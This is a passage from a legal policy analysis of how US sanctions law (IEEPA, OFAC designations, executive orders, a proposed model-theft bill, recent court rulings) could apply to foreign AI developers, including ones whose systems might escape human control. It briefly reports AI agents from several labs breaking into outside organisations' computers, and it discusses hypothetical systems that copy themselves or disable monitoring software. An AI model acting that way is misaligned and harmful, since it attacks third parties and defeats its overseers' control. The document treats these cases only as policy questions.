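The 2019 order defines a "foreign adversary" to include private persons as well as governments, if their conduct seriously harms national security or Americans' safety. In theory, then, a reckless developer in a friendly country could itself be a foreign adversary. But Commerce's published list of adversaries consists of governments, such as China's and Russia's, plus the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. Adding a software company from an allied country would be very unusual.

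### The Moscow centre and the election emergency

Treasury has already used another emergency against people who misused AI. On 31 December 2024, it sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation founded by the nationalist writer Aleksandr Dugin, and its director, Valery Korovin. It acted under Executive Order 13848, in which Trump declared an emergency in September 2018 over foreign interference in American elections.

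According to Treasury's announcement, the centre worked for Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. It used generative AI to quickly write false stories about the 2024 election, and published them on a network of at least 100 websites that imitated real news outlets. It ran the AI tools on its own server, which the GRU helped pay for, so that no foreign hosting company could shut them down. Treasury also accused the centre of manipulating a video to make baseless accusations against a vice-presidential candidate. On the same day, Treasury listed an Iranian organisation over its own attempts to influence the election.

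Treasury didn't sanction the developers of the AI tools. The order covers material support for election interference, so Treasury could have a case against a developer that knowingly supplied such a centre. But the order defines interference as activity by a foreign government or someone acting for one. If a person in Portugal with no government ties used a model to make fake videos of candidates, the order would cover neither him nor the developer.

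The order also has an unusual provision that could expose a big AI developer to sanctions because of what its government did. If a foreign government has interfered in an election, the Secretaries of State and the Treasury must recommend whether to sanction some of that country's largest businesses, including at least one technology company where appropriate. These sanctions would be retaliation for the interference and would not depend on whether the developer's models are dangerous.

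The emergency that Trump declared in 2018 over foreign election interference is too narrow to support a general order on AI. The cyber emergency already covered election tampering by then, and he could have extended it again. He may have declared a separate emergency because propaganda doesn't require hacking. So even Presidents who often extend existing emergencies sometimes choose to declare a new one.

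### Could the 2023 finding support an asset freeze?

The best candidate for an order against a Chinese laboratory is the emergency that Biden declared in the White House's *Executive Order 14105* (2023). The argument that it could support blocking sanctions, and not just the investment rules, goes roughly like this:

1. The emergency is in force, since Trump extended it in August 2026.
2. The declared threat is the progress that countries of concern are making in sensitive technologies. Biden found that some American investments "risk exacerbating this threat", so the investments are not the threat itself.
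3. AI is one of the technologies that the finding names, and a leading Chinese laboratory contributes to China's progress in it. This can be true of a civilian laboratory, because the finding says that these countries remove the barriers between civilian and military work.
4. Blocking the laboratory would slow that progress by cutting it off from American cloud services, suppliers and dollar payments.
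5. Once the President has declared an emergency, he can use any of IEEPA's powers against the threat. He doesn't give up the others by starting with a mild one.

If all five are right, the President could order the blocking of Chinese laboratories without declaring anything new.

A laboratory could dispute the second premise by arguing that the whole emergency is about American money. The order's title refers to "United States investments", every measure in it concerns investment, and Biden described open investment as a cornerstone of American economic policy. But the finding doesn't define the emergency that way. Under the order, Treasury is also to advise the President regularly on whether "new action should be taken" against the threat, which suggests that Biden expected more measures to follow.

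The third premise is weaker. The finding covers technologies that are "critical" for military and similar purposes, not everything a Chinese AI company makes. A model able to find flaws in American software plausibly matters to China's cyber capabilities, but an app that plans holidays is unlikely to. If the government's only evidence were that China mixes civilian and military research, it could use the same argument against almost any programmer in the country. A sensible order would therefore include criteria that separate critical technologies from the rest, such as military customers or proven cyber abilities.

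The fourth premise may be wrong in practice, because a freeze might not do much to slow a laboratory with Chinese chips and Chinese investors. This probably wouldn't matter in court, because a freeze acts directly on the company making the progress and so is much more closely connected to the declared threat than the drug tariffs were to fentanyl.

The COINS Act wouldn't prevent the President from widening an existing emergency to cover dangerous AI. Although the act has its own part on sanctions, Congress left the President's other powers to sanction foreign companies intact.

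The argument is therefore a good one, at least for a laboratory whose work has clear military or intelligence value, but the President would have to sign a new order with criteria for blocking, because the existing order contains none. Treasury may use all of IEEPA's powers "to carry out the purposes of this order", and a bold official might read that as permission to start freezing assets, but the order's purpose is to regulate investment.

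### Accidents and friendly countries

The 2023 finding is about a foreign government gaining an advantage over the United States. Its examples are better weapons, broken codes and other applications that could give countries of concern "military advantages". An accident is a different kind of danger, because if a Chinese laboratory lost control of an AI system, the Chinese army might suffer as much as anyone.

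A President who feared an accident could still use the finding against that laboratory, since a system capable enough to escape its developer would probably also be useful for hacking or intelligence. The official reason would be China's progress in AI, not the risk of an accident. That may be lawful, but a careful laboratory with an equally capable model would meet the same criteria, so neither would have much reason to spend money on safety. The President could address this by adding safety failures to the criteria, but he would then be openly using the emergency against a danger the finding doesn't mention, and the sanctioned laboratory would have a much better argument that the threat was new.

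The finding is of almost no use against a developer in a friendly country. It applies to countries of concern, and the order's annex lists only China, Hong Kong and Macau. A Chinese company that moves abroad may still be within reach, because the order's definitions also cover Chinese citizens who aren't US persons, wherever they live, and any entity they own. If a blocking order used the same definitions, it could cover a Chinese-owned laboratory in Singapore but not a British-owned one in London. The President can add countries to the annex, but to add Britain he would have to find that it was pursuing a long-term strategy to counter American capabilities in a way that threatened US national security.

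## Which developers could be sanctioned only after a new emergency declaration?

The President would need a new emergency declaration, or a new statute, to sanction a developer whose only fault is that it may lose control of its AI system. But he could sanction developers in places such as Russia and China under existing emergencies. Declaring a new emergency would be fairly easy, but writing criteria that distinguish reckless developers from merely large ones would be harder. The two best-developed proposals of 2026 don't include such criteria, because both are about copying American models.

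### The loss-of-control case, program by program

Suppose a developer works in a country that is not under US sanctions, sells only to ordinary businesses, and built its model without copying anyone. Its system might escape its control but has not done so.

| Program | What is missing | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber order | A break-in or an attempt at one | The system gets into somebody else's computer |
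| PAIPA | A theft of American trade secrets | The developer turns out to have used stolen files |
| Weapons order | Anyone's effort to make or obtain a weapon | A weapons laboratory becomes a customer |
| Human rights order | Abuse that somebody has committed or attempted | An abusive police force becomes a customer |
| Election order | Interference in an American election for a foreign government | That government's propagandists become customers |
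| Sector orders on Russia, Iran and Cuba | Work in one of those economies | The developer opens an office in Moscow |
| NS-CMIC List | Work in China's defense or surveillance technology sector | The developer takes on such work, though it would only face a ban on trading its securities |
| Outbound investment program | A tie to a country of concern | A Chinese company buys the developer, though Americans would only lose the right to invest |
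| Supply-chain emergency | An American deal for a foreign adversary's technology | Commerce names the developer's country as an adversary and an American company buys the model |

Only the first row has anything to do with whether the developer can control its system, and by then the system has already escaped.

The weapons order comes closest to covering the danger itself, because the State Department can use it to act on a risk. But the risk has to be that the developer will contribute to a weapons effort by a person or country. The order would not cover an escaped AI system that designed a weapon by itself, because a computer program is not a person or a country.

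### An allied laboratory and a stubborn one

Neither the Russia program nor the 2023 emergency over China's technological progress would reach a laboratory in Paris owned by French investors.

Even the milder investment rules wouldn't apply to the Paris laboratory. According to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026), the 2025 law behind them covers companies that are established in a country of concern, directed or controlled by such a country, or at least half owned by owners there. A Chinese fund's 20 percent stake, without control, wouldn't bring the laboratory under the law.

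IEEPA has no exemption for allies. In February 2025, for example, Trump declared an emergency over drugs and migrants arriving from Canada. But American officials would normally ask the French government to deal with a French laboratory first, since France, unlike the US Treasury, can inspect it or shut it down.

In the other variant, a group of governments has agreed that developers of the most capable systems must let outside experts test those systems and must keep a reliable way to switch them off. A laboratory in a country that didn't join the agreement refuses to do either.

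Refusing to take precautions isn't a ground for sanctions under any program in the table, although this developer seems more blameworthy than the original one because it knows which precautions other people consider necessary and has decided against them. The refusal would matter only as evidence. If the system later broke into somebody's computer, Treasury could cite the refusal to argue that the developer was responsible.

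A new order could make the refusal itself sanctionable. That would be awkward if the United States hadn't joined the agreement either, or if it let American developers ignore it.

### Why the programs miss this developer

Existing programs target developers for their past acts, customers or nationality, not for the danger of a system under development. Presidents created most of these programs in response to harm that foreigners were already causing, so the criteria describe that harm and the people responsible for it. Treasury could therefore sanction a Moscow laboratory today even if it were careful, but couldn't sanction a Paris laboratory merely for being reckless.

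If an AI system could escape for good, a sanctions criterion that applies only after the escape is close to useless. Still, punishing acts has some advantages over punishing risk. A company accused of a break-in can dispute the facts or stop doing it, while one accused of being dangerous has to argue about the future. If officials turn out to be wrong about the danger, they will have ruined a business for no reason, so a criterion about risk should be written very carefully.

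### What a new declaration needs

To declare an AI emergency, the President would have to meet the usual requirements by finding an "unusual and extraordinary" threat that comes at least substantially from abroad and reporting to Congress. To renew the emergency each year, he would have to notify Congress and publish a notice in the 90 days before its anniversary. IEEPA doesn't require an agency to investigate and make findings before he acts, though several tariff laws do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for the President to Impose Tariffs* (2025).

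Congress would be unlikely to end the emergency over the President's veto, but the National Emergencies Act is supposed to guarantee at least a vote. A committee has 15 calendar days to report a resolution, and the full chamber then has three days to vote on it. In March 2025 the House avoided these deadlines by adopting a rule that the remaining days of the session wouldn't count as calendar days for resolutions against the emergencies Trump had declared on 1 February. The Senate voted on 2 April to end the emergency over Canada, but individual House members couldn't force a vote on the resolution.

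Courts would probably accept the President's finding, as they have before, but judges are more willing to examine the measures a President then takes. In a 1975 case about President Nixon's surcharge on imports, an appeals court required the measure to be reasonably related to the emergency. The Supreme Court has since refused to follow that court on tariffs, but IEEPA itself requires measures to "deal with" the declared threat. Freezing the assets of a laboratory that may lose control of its system should meet this requirement, particularly if the laboratory can get the freeze lifted by making the system safer.

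Which developers could be sanctioned would depend heavily on the declaration's wording. An emergency declared over foreign AI systems that may escape human control wouldn't support sanctions for distillation. One declared over foreign AI in general could support sanctions for almost anything, but it would be hard to defend as a response to a particular threat.

### Is the danger foreign?

American developers create the same danger, and the public evidence of it comes largely from them. OpenAI's agents probably broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and models from Anthropic and Meta have also hacked outside organisations (Hansen 2026, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*). After the OpenAI incident, House members proposed a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI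 hack*). The Paris laboratory could reasonably question whether the danger has its source abroad, since it is at least as great in California.

IEEPA requires only a "substantial part" of the threat to come from abroad, which needn't be the larger part. The President could also define the threat as foreign, as he did in August 2026 when he declared an emergency over "the foreign supply" of power-grid equipment. The declared threat doesn't include American transformers, although they can have security flaws too.

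That comparison is imperfect. Officials worry about a foreign electrical transformer because a foreign government might have built a back door into it, whereas an AI system that runs out of control would be just as harmful wherever it was developed.

Congress can regulate a laboratory in California directly, whereas sanctions may be the only way for the US government to put pressure on one abroad. This is a good reason to use IEEPA for foreign developers, but only if the United States actually regulates its own. If officials froze a French laboratory's assets over risks that they let American companies take, many people would conclude that they were protecting those companies from competition.

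Judges might also suspect that national security is a pretext. *Trade, Tariffs, Sanctions and Security* (Evans 2026) argues that courts should defer to the government when it is trying to stop an adversary from getting stronger, and defer much less when it is trying to help American industry, where national security is more likely to be a pretext. An order about AI accidents in France doesn't fit either category well, because France isn't an adversary and preventing an accident isn't industrial policy. If a court adopted this approach, the laboratory would try to show that the order was really meant to help American industry.

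### The power-grid order as a model

The August emergency shows how a President can base a program on risk. The order is Executive Order 14421 in the Federal Register, though the White House published it as 14420. Baker McKenzie says it significantly expands Trump's 2020 order.

In the order, the White House asserts that foreign actors are exploiting weaknesses in the grid, but it doesn't describe an attack. Its example is that foreign equipment "might have digital backdoors". So a President can declare an emergency mainly over what could happen, as he would have to for loss of control.

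A purchase of foreign-made equipment becomes illegal only if the Energy Secretary makes two findings. The first is that the supplier belongs to, or is under the control, jurisdiction or direction of, a "Covered Foreign Entity". The second is that the purchase poses one of the following:

- an "undue risk" of sabotage, unauthorised access or supply disruption affecting the grid;
- an undue risk of "catastrophic effects" on critical infrastructure or the economy; or
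- some other unacceptable risk to national security or to Americans' safety.

The order doesn't define "undue", "catastrophic" or "unacceptable", so the Secretary has wide discretion. The definition of a Covered Foreign Entity gives the Secretary almost as much discretion. It includes countries under an American arms embargo, and the Secretary can add others after consulting defense and intelligence officials and deciding that their conduct is "detrimental to the national security or foreign policy of the United States". The department's rules can name "particular countries or persons", so the Secretary could apparently add a single company in a friendly country.

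Under the order, the Secretary can also approve a risky purchase if the parties take precautions, and can publish a list of suppliers that qualify in advance. The Secretary can require owners to monitor, disconnect or replace equipment that is already installed. Mondaq notes that the order isn't a blanket ban. Its practical effect depends on rules that the Energy Department must publish within 120 days, by 24 December 2026.

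Much of this would suit an order on AI. The President could declare an emergency over foreign systems that may escape human control and let a cabinet secretary decide which ones pose an undue risk of catastrophe. Developers could avoid restrictions by accepting safety measures, and those with good records could qualify in advance. Officials could apply the order to the Paris laboratory without calling France an adversary.

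But the grid order restricts what Americans buy, and the Paris laboratory may sell nothing in the United States. To affect the laboratory, the President would have to restrict what Americans supply to it, such as cloud computing and investment, or block its property.

The Energy Secretary's wide discretion is also a poor model if the aim is to make laboratories safer. A laboratory needs to know in advance how safe it must be, and it can't learn that from the words "undue risk".

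### What criteria could an AI order use?

A compute threshold would be the simplest criterion. The President's order could cover any foreign developer that trains a model with more than a certain number of computing operations, the kind of threshold Biden used in his 2023 reporting rule. A developer would know before training whether the order applied.

But computing power is as poor a criterion here as it is in the investment rules. Officials would also struggle to find out how much computing a foreign laboratory had used. The biggest problem is that every large laboratory would meet the criterion, so none could avoid sanctions by improving its safety.

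Failed evaluations would be more direct evidence of the danger. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it tries to copy itself or disable the software that monitors it. American officials could test an open-weight model or one they could access over the internet. They couldn't test a model still in training without the developer's help, although the danger may begin then.

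Officials would also have to choose the tests and a pass mark, and experts would dispute their choices. If officials relied on developers' published results, developers would publish less. Some American models might also fail the tests, which would revive the argument about whether the threat is foreign.

Refusal of inspection is probably the best of these criteria, because it concerns something the laboratory has done and can undo. But the laboratory might have good reasons to refuse. It could fear that American inspectors would pass its secrets to American competitors or intelligence agencies, or its own government might forbid the visit. A secretive laboratory might also refuse even if its system is safe. The President could partly address these objections by accepting inspectors from the laboratory's own government or an international body.

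A good order would probably combine the criteria. It could use computing power only to decide which developers must accept an inspection, and block only those that refuse or that learn of a serious problem and carry on without fixing it. Developers would then know how to avoid being sanctioned, although officials would still have to decide which problems were serious. The order could also cover companies that knowingly rent computers to a developer that has refused an inspection.

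### What the tariff ruling changes

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against tariffs imposed under IEEPA. The ruling limits IEEPA but does not threaten ordinary blocking sanctions.

The government had argued that the words "regulate" and "importation" in IEEPA's list of presidential powers authorized tariffs. The Court rejected this argument for several reasons. A tariff is a tax, and the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. The list contains nine verbs, including "investigate", "regulate" and "prohibit", but doesn't include tariffs or duties, which Congress mentions expressly when it delegates the power to impose them. The government couldn't name any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax. No earlier President had read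 IEEPA to include a power to raise revenue.

None of this applies to blocking a developer's property. The Court treated blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as plainly allowed under IEEPA. One of its examples was a 1995 order that prohibited dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. An order against a dangerous AI developer would use the same kind of power.

The ruling limits what the President could ask for in return for leniency. He probably couldn't use IEEPA to raise money by charging foreign developers a share of their American revenue for permission to operate.

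A sanctioned developer might also cite the part of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive branch to have clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic and political importance. Roberts refused to make an exception for emergency laws. The developer could argue that Congress never clearly gave the President the power to regulate AI research around the world.

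This argument would probably fail against a normal freeze. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of the opinion. Three others in the majority thought the doctrine unnecessary, and the three dissenters objected to applying it to foreign affairs. Presidents have also used IEEPA for sanctions throughout its history, whereas the tariffs were new. The argument would be stronger against an order that set detailed safety rules for a whole industry and enforced them with the threat of blocking.

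The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) calls the holding "narrow, but significant", which seems right. The Court didn't decide whether the drug and trade emergencies were genuine, so the ruling is little help to a developer arguing that an AI emergency isn't genuine.

### The proposed distillation order

The distillation order that Just Security recommended is part of a plan with three stages:

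1. Commerce puts DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax on the Entity List. It needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that they have acted against US interests or pose a significant risk of doing so.
2. The President declares an emergency over the copying and stops American cloud companies from supplying the three developers with computing power for training. Treasury blocks executives, researchers and engineers who took part in distillation, along with the proxy services that ran the fake accounts, but not the developers themselves.
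3. If the copying continues, Treasury blocks the developers and then targets foreign cloud companies and chip smugglers that help them.

The second stage is meant to fix weaknesses in the first. The Entity List doesn't prevent Chinese developers from renting American computing power through intermediaries or carrying training data to computers in Southeast Asia, and they have done both. Listed technology companies have also set up new subsidiaries within weeks to continue the restricted work.

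Sanctions on individual engineers seem harsh, since an engineer may have had little say in how the company got its training data. But the restriction on cloud computing is a good idea, and it would suit a loss-of-control order even better, because it would directly limit the dangerous activity while leaving the laboratory able to pay its safety staff. Just Security also proposes an exception in the first stage for talks about AI safety. A loss-of-control order would need a similar exception in every stage, because officials would want to discuss the danger with the laboratory.

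As proposed, though, the order covers only copying, such as distilling an American model, regardless of how careful the laboratory is. It would not cover a reckless laboratory that built its own model.

### A statute instead of an emergency

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would let the President block companies that copy American models. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the bill on 15 April 2026. Its likely targets include DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and possibly larger companies, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

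The bill as introduced would fill most of the gaps that make the copying case hard under existing law. It defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed model's capabilities without permission to build or improve another model. The copier must also have got around access controls, used false or unauthorised credentials, or broken terms of use that specifically prohibit such copying. Officials wouldn't need to identify a trade secret or show that a particular copier threatened the United States. They could infer the copier's purpose from the number, pattern and timing of its questions.

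The bill names China and Russia as countries of concern and lets the Secretary of State add certain others. But its definition of an "entity of concern" also includes any foreign person that carries out such an attack, so it would cover a Brazilian developer.

The State Department would have 180 days to identify who had carried out attacks and who had sold the attackers fraudulent access. It would publish the attackers' names, and an interagency committee would vote on whether to add companies to the Entity List. The President could then block the property of those identified, but wouldn't have to.

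The President probably wouldn't have to declare an emergency before imposing sanctions under this bill, though this is less certain than under PAIPA. The bill's blocking clause lets him act "pursuant to" IEEPA as a whole, so a sanctioned company could argue that IEEPA's requirement to declare an emergency applies. He could declare one anyway to be safe.

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends the word "may", arguing that a President who can delay or withhold sanctions has bargaining power. That is true if the developers believe he might act, but the government's slowness to use PAIPA gives some reason to doubt that he would. Just Security also concedes that American responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property have historically been disappointing.

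The rule on terms of use is the bill's most questionable part. American companies write those terms, so they would help decide which foreign conduct the government could punish by freezing assets. A university researcher abroad who trained a small model on a chatbot's answers could be committing an "attack" under the bill. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, calls the bill a strong starting point but wants changes to protect legitimate research.

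The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 43–0 on 22 April, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill. The House passed its defense bill 219–206 on 22 July, but a motion to start debate in the Senate had failed eight days earlier, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) shows that by mid-October the Senate's version had passed committee but not the full Senate.

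The model theft bill doesn't appear to have become law by December 2026, and Hansen was still urging the government to pass it on 15 November. A much milder bill introduced in October would have a federal standards agency develop voluntary ways to detect and prevent distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, which mentions no sanctions.

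Trump doesn't appear to have declared an AI emergency or issued an AI sanctions order since the October sanctions on the companies tied to Ding, even though the White House accused Moonshot in July of copying Anthropic's Fable model.

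## Which legal limits apply to every program, old or new?

Three limits apply to every program, including any that a President might create by declaring an AI emergency. OFAC needs evidence that a developer meets the criteria OFAC cites. It can't use IEEPA to restrict the import or export of "information or informational materials". And it can freeze only things that count as property. The evidence requirement is the easiest to satisfy, because judges give OFAC a great deal of leeway. The limits on information and property matter mostly for open-weight models, and no court appears to have applied either limit to such a model.

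### How much proof OFAC needs

OFAC can designate a company if it has "reason to believe" that the company meets a program's criteria. No statute defines the phrase. It requires far less proof than a criminal conviction, and it seems closer to the suspicion that justifies a police search than to the proof needed to win a lawsuit. OFAC can rely on newspaper articles and second-hand accounts that a criminal court would exclude. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many of these cases, approved that practice in 2003, when the Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity, challenged its designation.

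IEEPA also lets the government show classified evidence to the judge alone. A developer accused of ordering a break-in might lose in court without seeing the intercepted message that convinced OFAC. Just Security describes the evidence behind such designations as "legally durable" but sometimes opaque to the public.

A listed company can petition OFAC for removal by arguing that the evidence was too weak or that circumstances have changed. It can also offer remedies, such as replacing its managers. An AI developer might offer to let inspectors test its models. OFAC has no fixed deadline for answering, and the freeze continues in the meantime.

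The company can also sue. The judge will decide only whether a reasonable person could have reached OFAC's conclusion from the evidence and whether OFAC explained its reasoning, not whether the company did what OFAC alleges. Companies rarely win on the evidence. In a 2007 case about another charity on OFAC's list, the D.C. Circuit called this kind of review "extremely deferential".

### The Xiaomi and Luokung injunctions

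Chinese companies have had more success against the Pentagon, and their cases show what weak evidence looks like. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed Xiaomi, the world's third-largest smartphone maker, as a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from trading its shares. Its two-page explanation relied on two facts from Xiaomi's annual report. Xiaomi planned to invest heavily in AI and 5G, and a Chinese ministry had honoured its chief executive, Lei Jun, as an outstanding builder of "Socialism with Chinese Characteristics".

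In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Rudolph Contreras of the US District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the listing three days before the trading ban was due to start. He found that the Pentagon had misquoted the statute and hadn't explained how the two facts made Xiaomi a military company. The law covered companies "affiliated with" the Chinese army or a ministry. The judge took that to mean effective control or common ownership, while the government's lawyers wanted it to include a common purpose.

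The evidence was weak even on the government's reading. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received Lei's award, including the makers of infant formula and a chili sauce. Xiaomi's competitors were also putting AI in their phones. The judge warned that if work on a technology with military uses were enough, the Pentagon could list any Chinese company that did it, and perhaps even American companies with Chinese subsidiaries. The Pentagon agreed that May to remove Xiaomi, according to PubKGroup's *U.S. Government Agrees to Remove Xiaomi from Communist Chinese Military Company List*.

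In the same month, Judge Contreras blocked the listing of Luokung Technology, a Chinese software company that the Pentagon considered an affiliate of the Chinese government. Law360's *Luokung Technology Corp. et al v. U.S. Department of Defense et al* (2021) reports that he thought the Pentagon had again interpreted affiliation too broadly. Luokung dropped its lawsuit in June, after Biden's new order let Americans buy its shares again.

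Both rulings were about affiliation. Xiaomi's AI plans couldn't prove that the Chinese state controlled the company, but they would be excellent evidence under a criterion that covers anyone working in a country's technology sector. How much proof OFAC needs to designate an AI developer therefore depends mostly on the criterion it uses.

### Three rulings from August 2026

The Pentagon made similar mistakes with WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that tests and makes drugs for pharmaceutical companies. It listed WuXi in June 2026, partly because it believed a state-owned aviation group's investment fund held 5.32 percent of the company. In fact, WuXi shares made up 5.32 percent of the fund. WuXi estimated that the fund owned about 0.001 percent of the company.

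The Pentagon also claimed that WuXi had carried out drug studies with an army hospital and universities supervised by China's defense science agency. But the Pentagon's source listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory. It also listed the University of Michigan as the applicant for one study, so the Pentagon's reasoning would make the university a Chinese military company too. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the listing, although it acknowledged that it owed the Pentagon great deference.

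A week later, the D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon a partial victory in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). The Pentagon had found that DJI, a Chinese drone maker, knowingly received state assistance. Its evidence was a news article reporting that companies with DJI's official status enjoyed subsidies and tax breaks. The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably infer that DJI was receiving them. They also rejected DJI's complaint that Nissan and Volkswagen had the same status but weren't on the list. A sanctioned AI developer could expect a similar answer if it pointed to a more reckless competitor that OFAC had never investigated.

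The Pentagon kept secret its entire explanation of how DJI contributed to China's defense industry. The lower court upheld that finding without reading the explanation, relying instead on other parts of the Pentagon's report and on arguments from the government's lawyers. The D.C. Circuit sent this part of the case back because a court can uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave at the time. The lower court may now read the secret version. So OFAC could probably defend a designation with secret reasons, but not with reasons its lawyers thought of afterwards.

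The D.C. Circuit ruled for another Chinese company, a maker of laser sensors for cars, on 18 August in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. DOD* (2026). The court held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before making a final decision, because the listing damaged Hesai's reputation and shut it out of some government contracts. The court left the listing in place while the Pentagon corrects the error.

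OFAC probably wouldn't have to give an AI developer the same warning before freezing its property. The Hesai opinion accepts that the government may act first when a warning would defeat the purpose, citing a case about the seizure of a yacht that its owner could have moved or hidden. A developer could empty a bank account even faster. Presidents usually include a finding in their blocking orders that a warning would defeat the purpose. A foreign developer with no property or presence in the United States may have no constitutional right to a warning.

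OFAC would have more trouble justifying a lack of advance warning if it imposed only an investment ban, or if officials had already publicly threatened the developer for months. The judges in Hesai's case doubted that a warning would have given the company any new reason to hide evidence, since it already knew the Pentagon was interested in it.

### What should OFAC's file on an AI developer contain?

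OFAC would need evidence of what the developer did and a written explanation of how that meets the criterion. In the intrusion case, server records should show that the agents belonged to the developer rather than to a customer. In the copying case, payment records or shared network addresses could tie the fake accounts to a particular laboratory. OFAC could use an American company's investigation but should check that it supports the designation's allegations. The Pentagon lost the WuXi case because it misread its sources rather than because they were too weak.

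An order about loss of control would require OFAC to show a danger. A court would ask only whether a reasonable person could accept the evidence, so credible test results might be enough even if some experts disagreed with them. A refusal to allow an inspection would be easier to prove, since a single letter might be enough. The evidence would be weakest in a case like Xiaomi's, where officials cited only AI's military uses and the company's investment in it.

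### The exemption for information

50 U.S.C. § 1702(b) bars the President from using IEEPA to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of informational materials. Congress added this exemption in 1988 at the urging of Representative Howard Berman, after officials seized books and magazines from embargoed countries.

Treasury interpreted the exemption for informational materials narrowly. In 1990 a federal judge in New York let Treasury stop the television network ABC from paying Cuba for the right to broadcast the 1991 Pan American Games in Havana. Congress broadened the exemption in 1994. It now applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission", and its examples include films, photographs, CD-ROMs, artworks and news feeds.

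OFAC still distinguishes finished works from works made to order. Its Iran regulations don't exempt material unless it was "fully created and in existence" when the parties made their deal, and they don't exempt substantive changes to an existing work. An American can therefore import an Iranian novel but can't pay the novelist an advance for the next one. OFAC makes an exception for prepaid magazine subscriptions. In 2003 it told an engineers' association that it needed a licence to edit papers by Iranian authors. Publishers sued, and OFAC gave general permission for most publishing work the following year.

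A federal appeals court applied this distinction to software in *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011). The defendant, a chemical engineer in Pennsylvania, had sold Iranian companies a program containing information about chemical production and agreed to do further work for them. The court upheld his conviction, partly because it deferred to OFAC's interpretation of the exemption. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). A judge outside the appeals court's territory could now reject OFAC's distinction because the statute doesn't mention it.

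### What the TikTok judges decided

Courts used the exemption to block most of Trump's TikTok ban in 2020. His officials planned to stop Americans from downloading the app and later to cut off its hosting and other technical services. On 27 September Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the download ban. In October Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia blocked the restrictions on technical services at the request of three people who made videos for TikTok. Judge Nichols blocked the remaining restrictions in December.

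The government argued that it was regulating deals between companies, not videos. The judges replied that the deals allowed Americans to exchange videos with people abroad, and the exemption covers indirect restrictions as well as direct ones. A judge in California had blocked the similar ban on WeChat a week before the first TikTok ruling, but on free speech grounds. All these rulings were preliminary, and Biden revoked the orders before any appeals court settled the question.

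TikTok's users were exchanging works that people had made. AI model weights, the numbers a model learns during training, are less obviously informational materials, because people don't download them to read. No court appears to have decided whether weights or a model's answers qualify.

### Downloads, subscriptions and custom work

An American who downloads published weights has a good argument that the exemption applies. The weights are finished before the download, and the statute covers information in any format. Courts have held that computer source code can be protected speech even though it also makes a machine do things. The statute excludes some material controlled for export, but that exclusion is about exports, and an American who downloads a Chinese model is importing it.

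On the other reading, weights are a tool, so the exemption doesn't cover them. Every example in the statute is something people read, watch or listen to, but a person who opens a file of weights sees only billions of numbers. If the exemption covered anything stored as data, a foreign company could sell Americans hacking software and call it information. That concern is reasonable, but it seems to justify excluding software built for crime more than excluding every general-purpose model. For ordinary published weights, the broad reading seems somewhat stronger, particularly now that judges don't have to defer to OFAC.

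Paying for access to a hosted model is different, because the answers don't exist until the developer's computers produce them at the customer's request. Under OFAC's distinction, this looks like ordering a report from a foreign consultant. It differs from a magazine subscription, which the developer might offer as a comparison, because a magazine sends every reader the same articles. The developer's better argument is that Americans use the service to receive information from abroad, as TikTok's users did, and that the statute doesn't require the information to exist already. A court might accept that argument for a free chatbot, but it would be less likely to accept it for a paid agent that writes software or manages a warehouse, because then the customer is mainly buying work.

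Fine-tuning (training a finished model further for a particular purpose) is the easiest of these to classify if the developer does it for a client, because the developer is changing an existing work to order, which OFAC expressly excludes. Even a judge who rejected OFAC's distinction might call this an engineering service. This reasoning wouldn't apply to an American who fine-tunes a downloaded copy without the developer's help, because they aren't buying a service from the developer.

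### When software isn't property

IEEPA lets the President block "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". This power is very broad, but it covers only property. In August 2022, Treasury used the cyber order to sanction Tornado Cash, a service that mixes different people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Much of the service consisted of "immutable smart contracts", programs on a blockchain that run automatically and that nobody can change or remove.

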